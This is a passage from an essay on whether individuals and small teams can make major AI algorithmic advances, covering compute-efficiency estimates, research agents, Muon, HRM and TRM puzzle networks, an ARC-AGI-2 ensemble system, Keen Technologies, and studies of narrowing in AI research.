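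The evidence on the transformer supports the critic. Sanderson and colleagues estimated its gain in compute efficiency from translation results in the original paper. The smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and did at least as well as an older system that took 7.7 × 10^19, a 23-fold gain. The larger one took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and did about as well as a group of older models that took 1.2 × 10^21, a 52-fold gain. One H100 could complete the larger run in 16 hours. The advantage grew further at larger scale, but it was already clear in an experiment that a student could repeat today.

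The case that multi-query attention needed scale is even weaker. As a language model writes, it stores information about every earlier token. Normally, several parts of the attention mechanism each have their own store, but in multi-query attention they share one. The 2019 paper that introduced the method tested it on a small translation model, where it cut the time needed to write a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds with almost no loss of quality. A researcher could also calculate how much memory it would save in a model of any size.

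The experiments with small copies of GPT-2 measured how efficiently the models learned to predict text of a fixed length, where multi-query attention tends to do slightly worse. As *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains, its advantage is that it makes longer texts practical, and later methods recovered most of the lost quality. The experiments did not measure that advantage, so a gain below 1 in the table is not evidence that someone with a small budget would have overlooked multi-query attention.

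The table has other problems as evidence for Josephson's claim. The larger model has only about twice as many parameters as the smaller one, too small a difference to show how a method behaves at the frontier. In the larger model, both dependent methods reached a lower error than the unmodified model, so by the researchers' own definition their gains should be at least 1, but the paper gives 0.93 and 0.96. The supposedly independent methods also helped less in the larger model, and their combined gain fell by almost half. This may be partly because the researchers stopped training after 50,000 steps, although the full-size model would need about 600,000 to finish learning.

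The current version of the paper concedes that researchers may often first find compute-dependent ideas in small experiments. That is reasonable, but it means giving up the strongest form of the essay's claim.

### From a first result to a frontier method

Josephson's argument is stronger for the work that follows a first result. The original work on multi-query attention used around 10^19 FLOP, on the critic's estimate. According to Barnett, the experiments behind grouped-query attention, which recovered some of the quality that multi-query attention had lost, used 1.9 × 10^21, roughly 190 times as much. DeepSeek's more elaborate successor, multi-head latent attention, used 1.6 × 10^23, roughly 80 times as much as grouped-query attention. The compute used for mixtures of experts rose similarly, from around 10^19 FLOP for the first modern version to 1.2 × 10^23 for DeepSeek's.

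The critic admits the versions in current models probably depended on larger experiments, but thinks careful small experiments might have been enough. The three advances are also an unrepresentative sample. Very large improvements are easy to recognise, so researchers are likely to find them early and with little compute. The many smaller improvements that laboratories now keep private could be much harder to identify.

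Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that frontier companies regularly find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. On the curve fitted to the modern transformer, a tenfold gain cuts the removable error by 19%, a twofold gain by 6% and a 1.2-fold gain by less than 2%. A researcher could get a 2% difference just by tuning the new method more carefully than the old one. To confirm a small gain, they would have to tune both methods and repeat the comparison, which takes much more compute than noticing the transformer's advantage.

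They would also have to test the methods at several sizes to see how the gain changes. With runs of 10^17, 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP, the three smaller ones together add only 11% to the compute used by the largest. Running all four sizes with both the old and new methods would take about six days on one H100 and cost around $310, not including the tuning. If the gains from smallest to largest were 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4, the researcher could see a promising trend even though the method had made the two smallest models worse.

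Predicting the gain at the frontier is harder. Suppose the tests show only that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by between two and three. There are six such increases between 10^20 and 10^26 FLOP, so the gain would grow by a factor of 64 to 729, unless it stopped growing along the way. The researcher would know that the method deserved a larger test, but would need someone else's chips to run it.

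Another participant in the discussion replied that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. A thousandth of GPT-4's compute is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost roughly $28,000 at the same rental price. This is encouraging for small groups, but OpenAI was predicting how one known design would behave as it grew. That is probably easier than choosing the best of 50 new designs, each of which might stop improving at a different point.

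Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, has also argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson answers that "small" means something different in a large laboratory. A test on a few hundred H100 chips uses far less compute than GPT-4's training run, but far more than an independent researcher can usually afford. He thinks experiments of this size let laboratories identify methods that need large scale to work, without training a full frontier model each time.

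Neither side has measured how well small tests predict large ones. That would require a list of ideas tested first at small scale and then at large scale, including those that failed. Large laboratories must have many such results, but they rarely publish them. The public evidence supports the critic's claim that even a very large advance can start with an experiment that uses little compute. It also supports Josephson's claim that bringing an idea to the frontier has usually taken far more compute, though that doesn't establish that the inventor needed to supply that compute.

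How easy it is to find a new idea also depends on how many people have already looked. Tillman, writing for Forethought, suggests thinking of each level of compute as opening up a new pool of ideas. As chips get cheaper, more researchers can explore the pools that need less compute, while only a few organisations can explore the one that needs the most. A lone researcher therefore has the most competition and the fewest unexplored ideas, unless most people have been looking for the wrong thing. But an idea found with little compute can still be very valuable. If its gain grows with scale, a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of three today might cut it by a factor of 100 in a much larger model.

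### What laboratories spend on experiments

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. Its largest final training run around that time was probably for GPT-4.5. At $2 per chip hour, that run would have cost $170 million to $790 million, or 3 to 16% of the total, based on Epoch AI's estimates of its chips and training time. The final runs for other models would add to this share, but most of the money probably went on experiments and models that OpenAI did not release.

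MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI's international name) divide their much smaller budgets in a similar way, because even a company that copies an idea has to test whether it works with its own data and software. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 used about 16% of the chip hours its cluster could provide in a year.

A laboratory with a budget of this size can test many ideas that fail, while a researcher who can afford only one large project has to choose the right idea. If OpenAI spent $4 billion of its $5 billion on experiments, it could pay for about 7,500 projects as large as the most expensive one in Barnett's catalogue, at the same rental price. Some of the compute goes on producing training data or testing models before release, so the number of new ideas that OpenAI can test is lower.

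A laboratory can test only the ideas its staff propose, however much compute it has. It also needs engineering time and people to decide which results are worth following up, and both are scarce. AI research agents, which write code, run experiments and analyse the results, could ease both shortages.

### What research agents can do

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, compared with under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's contribution, and the share of work Claude leads may differ from its share of the progress.

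OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct it and still choose what to study. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

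Both companies have an interest in making their systems look capable, and outsiders cannot check the figures. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a very small independent test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the result may already understate what agents can do.

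In all of these reports, agents were better at carrying out research than at judging what was worth doing. They could therefore help an outsider who has good judgement but no staff. Like the inventors of the microprocessor in Benjamin Jones's example, a researcher with an unusual idea about learning may need someone else's help to make it work, for example to write fast chip software or find a fault in a training run. An agent can now do some of this work for much less than an engineer's salary, so one person may be able to take on some projects that used to need a small team.

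### Who gains most from cheaper research labour

An agent still needs chips for its experiments. At $2 per chip per hour, keeping 2,000 chips busy all year costs about $35 million, so replacing a researcher's salary with a much smaller bill for an agent hardly changes the cost of the project. The saving matters much more to someone who uses one H100, which costs about $17,500 a year.

Tom Cunningham and his co-authors, in their economic study of AI that improves itself, treat labour and compute as partial substitutes. More labour can make up for a shortage of compute to some extent, for example because agents can check the code before a run or design an experiment that needs fewer runs. A standard economic formula for this kind of relationship is

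R = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is the rate of progress, L is labour, C is compute for experiments, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. All three quantities start at 1. The table shows what happens if agents multiply labour by 100 while compute stays the same.

| How easily labour replaces compute | ρ | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 1 | 50.5 |
| Fairly well | approaching 0 | 10 |
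| Poorly | −1 | 1.98 |

In the last row, even unlimited labour could not raise progress above 2. Nobody has a reliable estimate of ρ for AI research, so it is unclear whether a given number of agents would transform a small research group or barely help it. Epoch AI's Anson Ho discusses a related limit, that fast software progress may require ever larger training runs. He calls the evidence for it shaky and thinks automated researchers might find ways around it.

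The critic of Josephson's essay makes rough estimates from the middle row. With the same human researchers, a fivefold cut in compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. If AI did all the research, the same cut would make progress about 3.5 times slower, because the laboratory would run fewer agents as well as fewer experiments. The critic assumes that progress depends on compute for experiments to the power 0.5 and on the number of parallel researchers to the power 0.25. The second exponent is lower because ten researchers working in parallel achieve less than one working ten times as fast.

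Under these assumptions, a laboratory with 1,000 times as much compute as an outsider, but the same number of human researchers, would progress about 32 times as fast. If both used agents in proportion to their compute, the laboratory would progress 178 times as fast. But a large laboratory usually has many more employees too. If it started with 1,000 times as many researchers, it would already progress 178 times as fast, and agents would not change that ratio. In both cases, agents would help the outsider do more but not catch up.

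The outsider could gain ground if extra agents added little to a project. An idea that needs one good implementation and a week on a few chips may not benefit from 10,000 agents. But a large laboratory can wait to see whether the idea works before assigning agents to it. The agents would then shorten the months a rival normally needs to reproduce a new method, making it harder for the outsider to build a lead.

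The largest laboratories also have better access to agents. They run their models on chips they already own or rent, and can use a new model internally before they sell it. Once the model is on sale, an outsider can rent an agent of nearly the same quality, but can't run nearly as many agents or as many experiments with each one.

A laboratory could even use agents to imitate a large number of lone researchers. Giving 1,000 agents one H100 each for a year would cost $17.5 million for the chips, not counting the cost of running the agents themselves. That is less than 0.1% of the $19 billion that, by one projection, OpenAI will spend on research and development compute in 2026. But the agents would probably be copies of a few models trained on much the same text, so they might keep proposing similar experiments. A thousand people working independently might have fewer skills between them,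 but they would probably disagree more about what to try.

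## What individuals and small teams have achieved recently

In 2024 Keller Jordan and six collaborators published Muon, a new method for adjusting a network's parameters. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, later used it to train a trillion-parameter model. Few recent ideas from small groups have been used at that scale. Other small teams have scored well on puzzles or led a benchmark for a few days. One famous programmer has been working on general AI since 2022 without a comparable result.

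### Muon and the speed contests

Jordan developed Muon while competing to train small networks as fast as possible. *Optimizing LLM Pre-Training* describes him as an independent researcher at the time. In his best-known contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors train a language model with about 124 million parameters until it performs as well as the smallest GPT-2. They publish their code, so everyone can start from the current record.

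Jordan distrusts papers about new optimisers, the procedures for adjusting parameters, however good the results look, and has said he trusts only speed contests. Someone who proposes a new optimiser has little reason to tune the old one carefully, but in a contest any rival can tune it and take the record.

The usual optimiser, AdamW, scales the adjustment to each parameter separately. Muon treats the parameters of a layer as a single table of numbers, or matrix, W. Each training step works as follows:

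1. Backpropagation produces a matrix G, which shows how the error changes with each parameter. The program adds G to a fraction μ of its running total from earlier steps: M ← μM + G.
2. It divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries and calls the result X.
3. Five times in a row, it replaces X with 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X.
4. It multiplies X by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from the parameters: W ← W − ηX.

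The third step distinguishes Muon. Any matrix combines several independent directions of change, each with its own strength, and a few are often much stronger than the rest. The formula turns each strength s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five rounds, strengths of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01 become about 0.68, 0.71 and 0.70, so the network learns from the weak directions about as fast as from the strong ones.

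The calculation consists of multiplying and adding matrices, which graphics processors do very quickly. Jordan and his collaborators claim that a model trained with Muon learns over 30% more from the same data, and that Muon adds less than 3% to the training time. Muon adjusts only the matrices inside the network, and AdamW still adjusts the other parameters.

The project's software page, *Muon optimizer*, lists the early results. Muon cut the record time for training a model to match the smallest GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it cut the time to reach 94% accuracy from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100, an older NVIDIA chip. Jordan's group also matched the largest GPT-2 with $175 of compute. One person could have paid for any one of these runs, though not necessarily for all the failed attempts before them.

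Competitors have since cut the speedrun record from 45 minutes to about 2.2. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from one period of improvement. Together they saved about 28 seconds, and the largest saved about four. Ten were changes to the model or its training, and six were pure engineering. Large companies are well suited to such patient work, but a loose group of volunteers can evidently do it too when experiments are cheap and everyone shares the results.

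Prime Intellect, an AI company, published logs of about 10,000 runs by AI agents working on the speedrun. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.

### How Muon reached a trillion parameters

Moonshot first used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot trained it on 5.7 trillion tokens and modified Muon by adding weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, and by changing the size of Muon's adjustments to the parameters.

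That second change corrects for the shape of the matrix. If a matrix has A rows and B columns, a typical entry in Muon's adjustment is about 1/√max(A, B), so large matrices get smaller adjustments than small ones. Moonshot multiplies the learning rate by 0.2√max(A, B). For a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096, the typical entry is 1/64 and Moonshot's factor is 12.8, and their product is 0.2. The product is the same for any other shape, and it is close to the typical entry in AdamW's adjustments, so a developer can keep the learning rate that already works with AdamW. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, now includes Muon with both Jordan's and Moonshot's versions of this rule.

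Moonlight's training took about 10^23 FLOP. At 40% of an H100's peak speed and $2 per chip hour, that would cost about $140,000, or 800 times as much as Jordan's $175 run. Many companies could afford that, but few individuals could. Moonshot also needed engineers to divide Muon's calculations among many chips.

It is less clear how much Muon helps at this size. Moonshot found that it saved about half the compute, according to Lingle's summary in *AdamW or Muon?*. But Moonshot had compared it with a poorly tuned AdamW, according to the research notes *Muon*. Wen and colleagues later tuned both optimisers carefully and found that Muon was 1.3 to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW in models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as efficient in a model of 1.2 billion. They projected that the advantage would disappear at around 7 billion.

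That projection now looks too pessimistic. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, using up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon consistently matched or beat AdamW. It also kept improving when the researchers increased the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments), while AdamW did not. Developers with thousands of chips want large batches because large batches keep all the chips busy. Large laboratories may therefore get part of Muon's value, even though Muon came from a contest on small models.

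Using Muon in the largest models also took some luck. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success at a trillion parameters to several favourable conditions. The training software of the time happened to store parameters in a way that kept most matrices in one piece, but newer versions no longer do this. Moonshot's model consisted mainly of small experts, so most of its matrices were small. Moonshot also divided the work in a way that spread Muon's calculations across the chips with little communication.

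A model with larger matrices would have been harder to train. *Dion* (2025) uses Meta's Llama 3 405B as an example. In theory, Muon would add only 0.5% to the calculations if no two chips did the same work, but with Moonshot's software, chips in groups of up to 1,024 would repeat some of each other's calculations. Engineers have since been working on more efficient versions. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes Muon as increasingly common in pretraining.

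Muon shows that a small group can still improve how companies train very large models. But the improvement is modest, probably less than a factor of two, and the models it is used to train are still ordinary transformers. Jordan's group also published it, so any laboratory could use it and none got a lasting lead from it.

### Small networks that solve puzzles

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a more unusual design. Fortune (2025) reports that two undergraduates, William Chen and Guan Wang, developed it in a brain research laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has nine authors and lists their main affiliation as Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore.

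HRM has only 27 million parameters and does not write out its reasoning in words. It keeps two sets of numbers, z_L for detailed work and z_H for overall planning, and updates them at different speeds:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) once every T steps

Here x is the puzzle, and f_L and f_H are two small transformers. After several rounds, the program turns z_H into an answer. It then repeats the whole process, starting from the latest z_L and z_H, so it can improve the answer up to 16 times. During training, the program compares each attempt with the correct answer and adjusts the parameters before the next attempt.

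The researchers tested HRM on ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version of the coloured-grid puzzles. They reported a score of 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high. They attributed the result to HRM's two-speed design, which they modelled on the brain.

The ARC Prize Foundation repeated the test on hidden puzzles and published the results in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which the foundation considered impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The foundation then changed one part of the system at a time to find out where the score came from:

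- **The two-speed design mattered little.** An ordinary transformer of the same size, in the same training program, came within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning.
- **Repeating the process mattered a lot.** Allowing one round of improvement instead of none added 13 points, and eight passes doubled the score from a single pass.
- **Most of the learning came from the test puzzles themselves.** HRM trains on the solved examples from the puzzles it will face, though not on the answers it has to produce. When ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%.
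- **Altered copies helped.** HRM trained on about 1,000 rotated, flipped or recoloured versions of each puzzle, but 300 worked almost as well.

HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code that it learns during training, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose examples it has not trained on, whereas a language model can read a new puzzle and try it without further training. HRM's score is high for its size, but it is weak evidence that the model's way of reasoning is general.

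Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, simplified the method. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, presents the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, which has 7 million parameters and one two-layer network in place of HRM's two larger ones. It keeps a current answer, y, and some working notes, z:

1. The network updates its notes six times using the puzzle, the answer and the existing notes: z ← net(x, y, z).
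2. It uses the notes to improve the answer: y ← net(y, z).
3. It repeats both steps twice more, and the program adjusts the parameters based on the last round.
4. The network carries y and z into the next attempt, for up to 16 attempts.

TRM in effect passes the puzzle through 672 layers, although it has parameters for only two. Jolicoeur-Martineau needed neither the brain analogy nor a mathematical assumption that HRM's developers had used to save memory. TRM traces errors back through a full round of calculation, while HRM traces them through only the last part. On a set of very hard Sudokus, this change alone raised accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%.

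| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network without repetition | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not public | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The figures come from Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper, and those for TRM and HRM are scores on the public puzzles. HRM scored about nine points lower on hidden puzzles, so TRM's score might fall there too. TRM also trains on the examples from its test puzzles, which makes the comparison with language models uneven.

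The experiments on ARC-AGI ran on four H100 chips for about three days. At $2 per chip hour, that costs about $580, and even 20 such runs would cost less than $12,000. Jolicoeur-Martineau says limited resources kept her from testing more repetition on harder problems, although she had computing help from Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and from Canada's national computing alliance.

However, more compute does not automatically improve TRM. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers and halved the number of repetitions, accuracy on Sudoku fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. She suspects that larger networks memorise the small training set. TRM also gives only one answer to each question, so it cannot write text as a language model does. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) describe these networks as promising but at an early stage.

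Other researchers have already used the idea. ARC Prize (2025) gave TRM its first prize for papers, and the team with the highest score in that year's contest combined parts of TRM with a more conventional system. That team's entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle.

HRM's developers have since tried to apply their design to language. According to Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*, the company trained a billion-parameter model from scratch on structured public datasets. *HRM-Text* (2026) claims competitive performance with less compute and raw text than usual, and concludes that pretraining is now feasible for small laboratories and even individuals.

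If that claim holds, it would be the strongest recent evidence for small groups, because large laboratories have spent the most on language. But the developers changed the network, the data and the training goal together. After the first HRM, the obvious test is to train an ordinary transformer with the same data and goal. If it does nearly as well, the network design is not the main reason for the saving. The result could still help people with little compute, but large laboratories could use the same data and training method.

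### Leading a benchmark with other companies' models

In early February 2026 an independent researcher had the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2. Johan Land (2026) describes his system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*. Land did not train a new model. He wrote software that gets several attempts at each puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 and then selects the best answers:

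1. The models make up to 29 attempts. In eight they read the grids as text, in ten they look at a picture, and in 11 they write a program to solve the puzzle. If the first eight attempts largely agree, the software stops there to save money.
2. Three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the attempts, including the reasoning, and picks two answers. A judge can also combine parts of several attempts into a new answer.
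3. A judge's first choice gets two points and the second gets one. The software submits the two answers with the most points, because the benchmark allows two guesses.

Land wanted varied attempts because the most common answer to a very hard puzzle is often wrong. In one case, 12 attempts gave one wrong answer and eight gave another, but the judges chose the only correct attempt. He also found that slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones. He suspects that the models read an exact picture as a table of numbers and focus less on the shapes.

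The system solved 72.9% of the hidden puzzles for $38.99 each. The best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%, and a system the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.0%.

On the public puzzles, Land's system solved 128 of 167 test grids. A simple majority vote among the same attempts would have solved 120. The judges added seven by choosing better answers and one by combining several, but they missed 17 grids for which at least one attempt was correct. Most of the score therefore came from running strong models many times in different ways, and less of it from Land's way of choosing between the results.

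Land developed the software over several months in late 2025 with help from AI tools. A full run cost about $2,400, and he could not afford to repeat the test with each part removed in turn. He also depended on OpenAI's service, and 84% of his requests to GPT-5.2 failed during the public run because of usage limits, delays and errors. A privacy setting prevented GPT-5.2 from running its own code while it worked on the hidden puzzles.

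Land submitted the system on 15 December 2025, and the foundation announced his result on 3 February 2026. Within days, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think beat it with 84.6%. Land had expected something like this, and wrote that newer models were already approaching his system's score at a fraction of the cost. He could run his software with stronger models as they appear, but he thinks its advantage over the best single model will probably shrink. ARC Prize expects AI companies to build general versions of such methods into their own products.

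### John Carmack's Keen Technologies

John Carmack is probably the best-known person trying to build general AI outside the large laboratories. He founded id Software, the games company that made Doom, and was chief technology officer of the virtual-reality company Oculus. In 2022 he started Keen Technologies to create AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's New Holy Grail* describes him as competing independently against the "groupthink" of scientists and big technology companies.

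John Carmack's AGI startup, Keen, raised $20 million in its first funding round. Carmack said he could have put up the money himself but took outside investment to help him focus, according to Slashdot's *John Carmack's AGI Startup Keen Raises $20M From Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross*. In 2023 he partnered with Richard Sutton, whose belief in agents that learn from experience fits Keen's research. *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots* puts the team at six people.

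One of Keen's main experiments is a robot that plays a real Atari console, watching the screen through a camera and moving a joystick. DeepMind's programs had reached human level on nearly all Atari games by 2020, but they played in a simulator. In *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), a talk published by the Alberta AI institute Amii, Carmack argues that researchers have become too comfortable with turn-based simulations, which can wait for the program to choose its next move. A real console keeps running while the program decides, and the robot must also cope with imperfect images and a joystick that takes time to move.

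This is a sensible way to study problems that simulations hide, but Keen has yet to publish a result comparable to Muon or TRM. Its goal, according to Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s Keen Technologies Partners To Speed Development of Artificial General Intelligence*, is a prototype by 2030 that shows "AGI signs of life", so it still has several years to succeed.

Money for early experiments is probably not Keen's main problem. At $2 per H100 hour, its $20 million would pay for about 37 projects as large as the most expensive one in Barnett's catalogue of innovations, not counting salaries. Carmack also has an experienced team and Sutton as a partner. With these advantages, Keen might have more to show if the missing idea were easy to find, but one company's progress over four years is weak evidence of how hard it is to find.

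### How far each attempt got

The cases look quite different when one asks separately who had the idea, who proved it at scale and who built a leading system.

| Case | Idea | Proof at scale | Leading system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Jordan and collaborators, building on earlier optimisers | Moonshot AI, with changes of its own | Muon is one part of Moonshot's models |
| HRM | A start-up and a university laboratory | A language model with a billion parameters, still in need of an independent comparison | No |
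| TRM | One researcher at Samsung, building on HRM | Not shown outside small puzzle networks | No, but it contributed to a winning contest entry |
| Land's system | One person, combining known techniques | On ARC-AGI puzzles, with models from large laboratories | Yes, on one benchmark for a few days |
| Keen Technologies | Carmack's team, partly in partnership with Sutton | No published result | No |

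Individuals and small teams did best at the first stage. Land reached the third without going through the second in the usual sense, because he used models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already paid to train. None of these cases is a lone-wolf breakthrough as defined earlier, because none has been decisive for AI as a whole.

TRM comes closest to the popular picture of a lone inventor, because Jolicoeur-Martineau wrote the paper alone, about a very small network. But she worked for Samsung, one of the world's largest technology companies. An employer can provide a salary and time to pursue ideas that fail, and she also had outside computing help. The low cost of her final experiments suggests that someone without these advantages could have run them, but not that such a person could have spent months finding out which experiments to run.

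Public contests helped most of these people get noticed. An unknown researcher can prove a result with a speed record or a score on hidden puzzles, without having a famous employer. Limits on time or money also keep large laboratories from winning just by using more chips. Outsiders have a harder time getting noticed when their idea improves something no contest measures, especially if the benefit appears only in a large model.

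The same contests also record attempts that usually go unnoticed. ARC Prize 2025 received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. Five teams won prizes for their scores, and nobody won the grand prize. Most of the others are unknown outside the contest, and people who work on an idea alone and give up may leave no record at all. Carmack is an exception because he was famous before he started.

Failures are mostly hidden, both at large laboratories and among outsiders, so a list of successes cannot show whether outsiders fail more often than large laboratories do. Four successes would mean a 10% success rate if 40 teams had tried, but only 0.01% if 40,000 had. That difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to spend years on an unusual idea, but it matters less for predicting whether any outsider will succeed.

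## Whether large organisations narrow the range of ideas tried

Although more than a thousand teams can enter a puzzle contest, only a few organisations can test an idea at the frontier. If they all back the same methods, other ideas may look weak only because nobody has tested them properly.

### How a field might narrow

Suppose each unusual idea has a 5% chance of working. A laboratory that can afford 50 tests has a 92% chance of at least one success. If tests become ten times as expensive, the same budget covers only five, and the chance falls to 23%. Managers then have good reason to spend the money on a recipe they already know. The richest laboratories can still pay for thousands of small tests, so this pressure is probably strongest when they decide what to try in a very large training run.

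Other people adapt to the standard method too. Engineers write software for it, and students learn it because employers want it. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI PhD graduates go straight into industry. Reviewers who know the standard method well are likely to ask why a new one does worse.

The economist Daron Acemoglu has modelled researchers who can either improve a dominant technology or keep an alternative alive. In his model, they mostly improve the dominant one, even when society would benefit from having both. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) explains that whoever preserves an alternative is unlikely to collect the full benefit.

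Public funding could make up for this, but it has become harder to get. In the 2025 financial year, the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants from roughly the same budget, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Allen and Taufer worry that academics who need grants for promotion will choose topics that attract money over topics they think important. They base this partly on their own experience and call for research into how often it happens.

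### What AI researchers write about

Klinger and colleagues looked for signs of narrowing in a popular online archive where researchers post papers before peer review. They collected 1.84 million papers on all subjects, up to August 2020, and picked out those on AI. A program sorted the words in the abstracts into 750 topics, of which the researchers dropped 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret. They then measured diversity in three ways:

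- **Balance** is how evenly the papers are spread over the topics.
- **Weitzman diversity** depends on the distances between topics, which are large for topics that rarely occur together. It ignores how many papers each topic has.
- **Rao-Stirling diversity** uses both, by adding up pᵢ · pⱼ · dᵢⱼ for every pair of topics, where p is a topic's share of the papers and d is the distance between the two topics.

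If two topics at a distance of 0.8 each have half the papers, their Rao-Stirling diversity is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If one topic grows to 90% of the papers, the diversity falls to 0.14.

Two measures of diversity, balance and Rao-Stirling, rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. A third, Weitzman, mostly levelled off earlier. The "narrowing" in the title is therefore mainly a halt in the growth of diversity, although a few of the repeat analyses show a decline. The data end more than two years before GPT-4, so they miss most of the rush into large language models.

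Papers involving companies were less diverse than other papers on every measure, in repeated samples of 1,000 papers from each group. The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues ran 18 regressions on 188 organisations, allowing for how many papers each had published. Half cannot isolate the effect of being a company, because they give every organisation its own constant and organisations do not change type. Companies were less diverse in eight of the other nine, but judging by the t-values, the difference was statistically significant in only two. The narrowest organisations seemed to include Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley.

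The study also measures the subjects of research more than ideas about how to build AI. Companies wrote relatively more about advertising and graphics processors, and universities more about medical scans, epidemics and law. A university that used the same neural network to study ten diseases could therefore look diverse, while a company testing two rival learning methods on one product might not. Companies also paid less attention to symbolic methods and other techniques outside deep learning, a result that bears more directly on unorthodox ideas.

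Companies could also influence what other researchers study. Papers involving companies had about 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for other papers, and the ratio was still about two to one after the researchers adjusted for topic, year and number of institutions. About 60% of the company papers also involved a university.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used the acknowledgements in about 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify their funders. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers that declared no funding. Company-funded papers also cited newer work and were slightly more likely to cite each other.

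Despite the title, the researchers counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit, so the results are not only about the technology giants. They probably missed research that employees do as part of their jobs, since such papers may have no grant to acknowledge. A preference for recent papers is consistent with companies mostly extending current methods, but people in any fast-moving subject cite recent work.

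Houssard compared papers and their code in four areas of AI. Academics working without companies still have noticeably different habits from industrial researchers. Mixed teams choose questions and work in ways closer to industry's, and their papers and code are more successful. This gives ambitious academics a reason to join such teams, although the teams may be more successful because companies choose academics who would have succeeded anyway.

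### Whether small teams are more disruptive

A larger body of research compares small teams with large ones in all of science. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Their study appeared in Nature in 2019 and became very influential. It uses a disruption index,

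D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. A paper that makes people forget its predecessors scores close to 1. A paper that people always cite together with its predecessors scores close to −1, and Wu and colleagues call it developmental.

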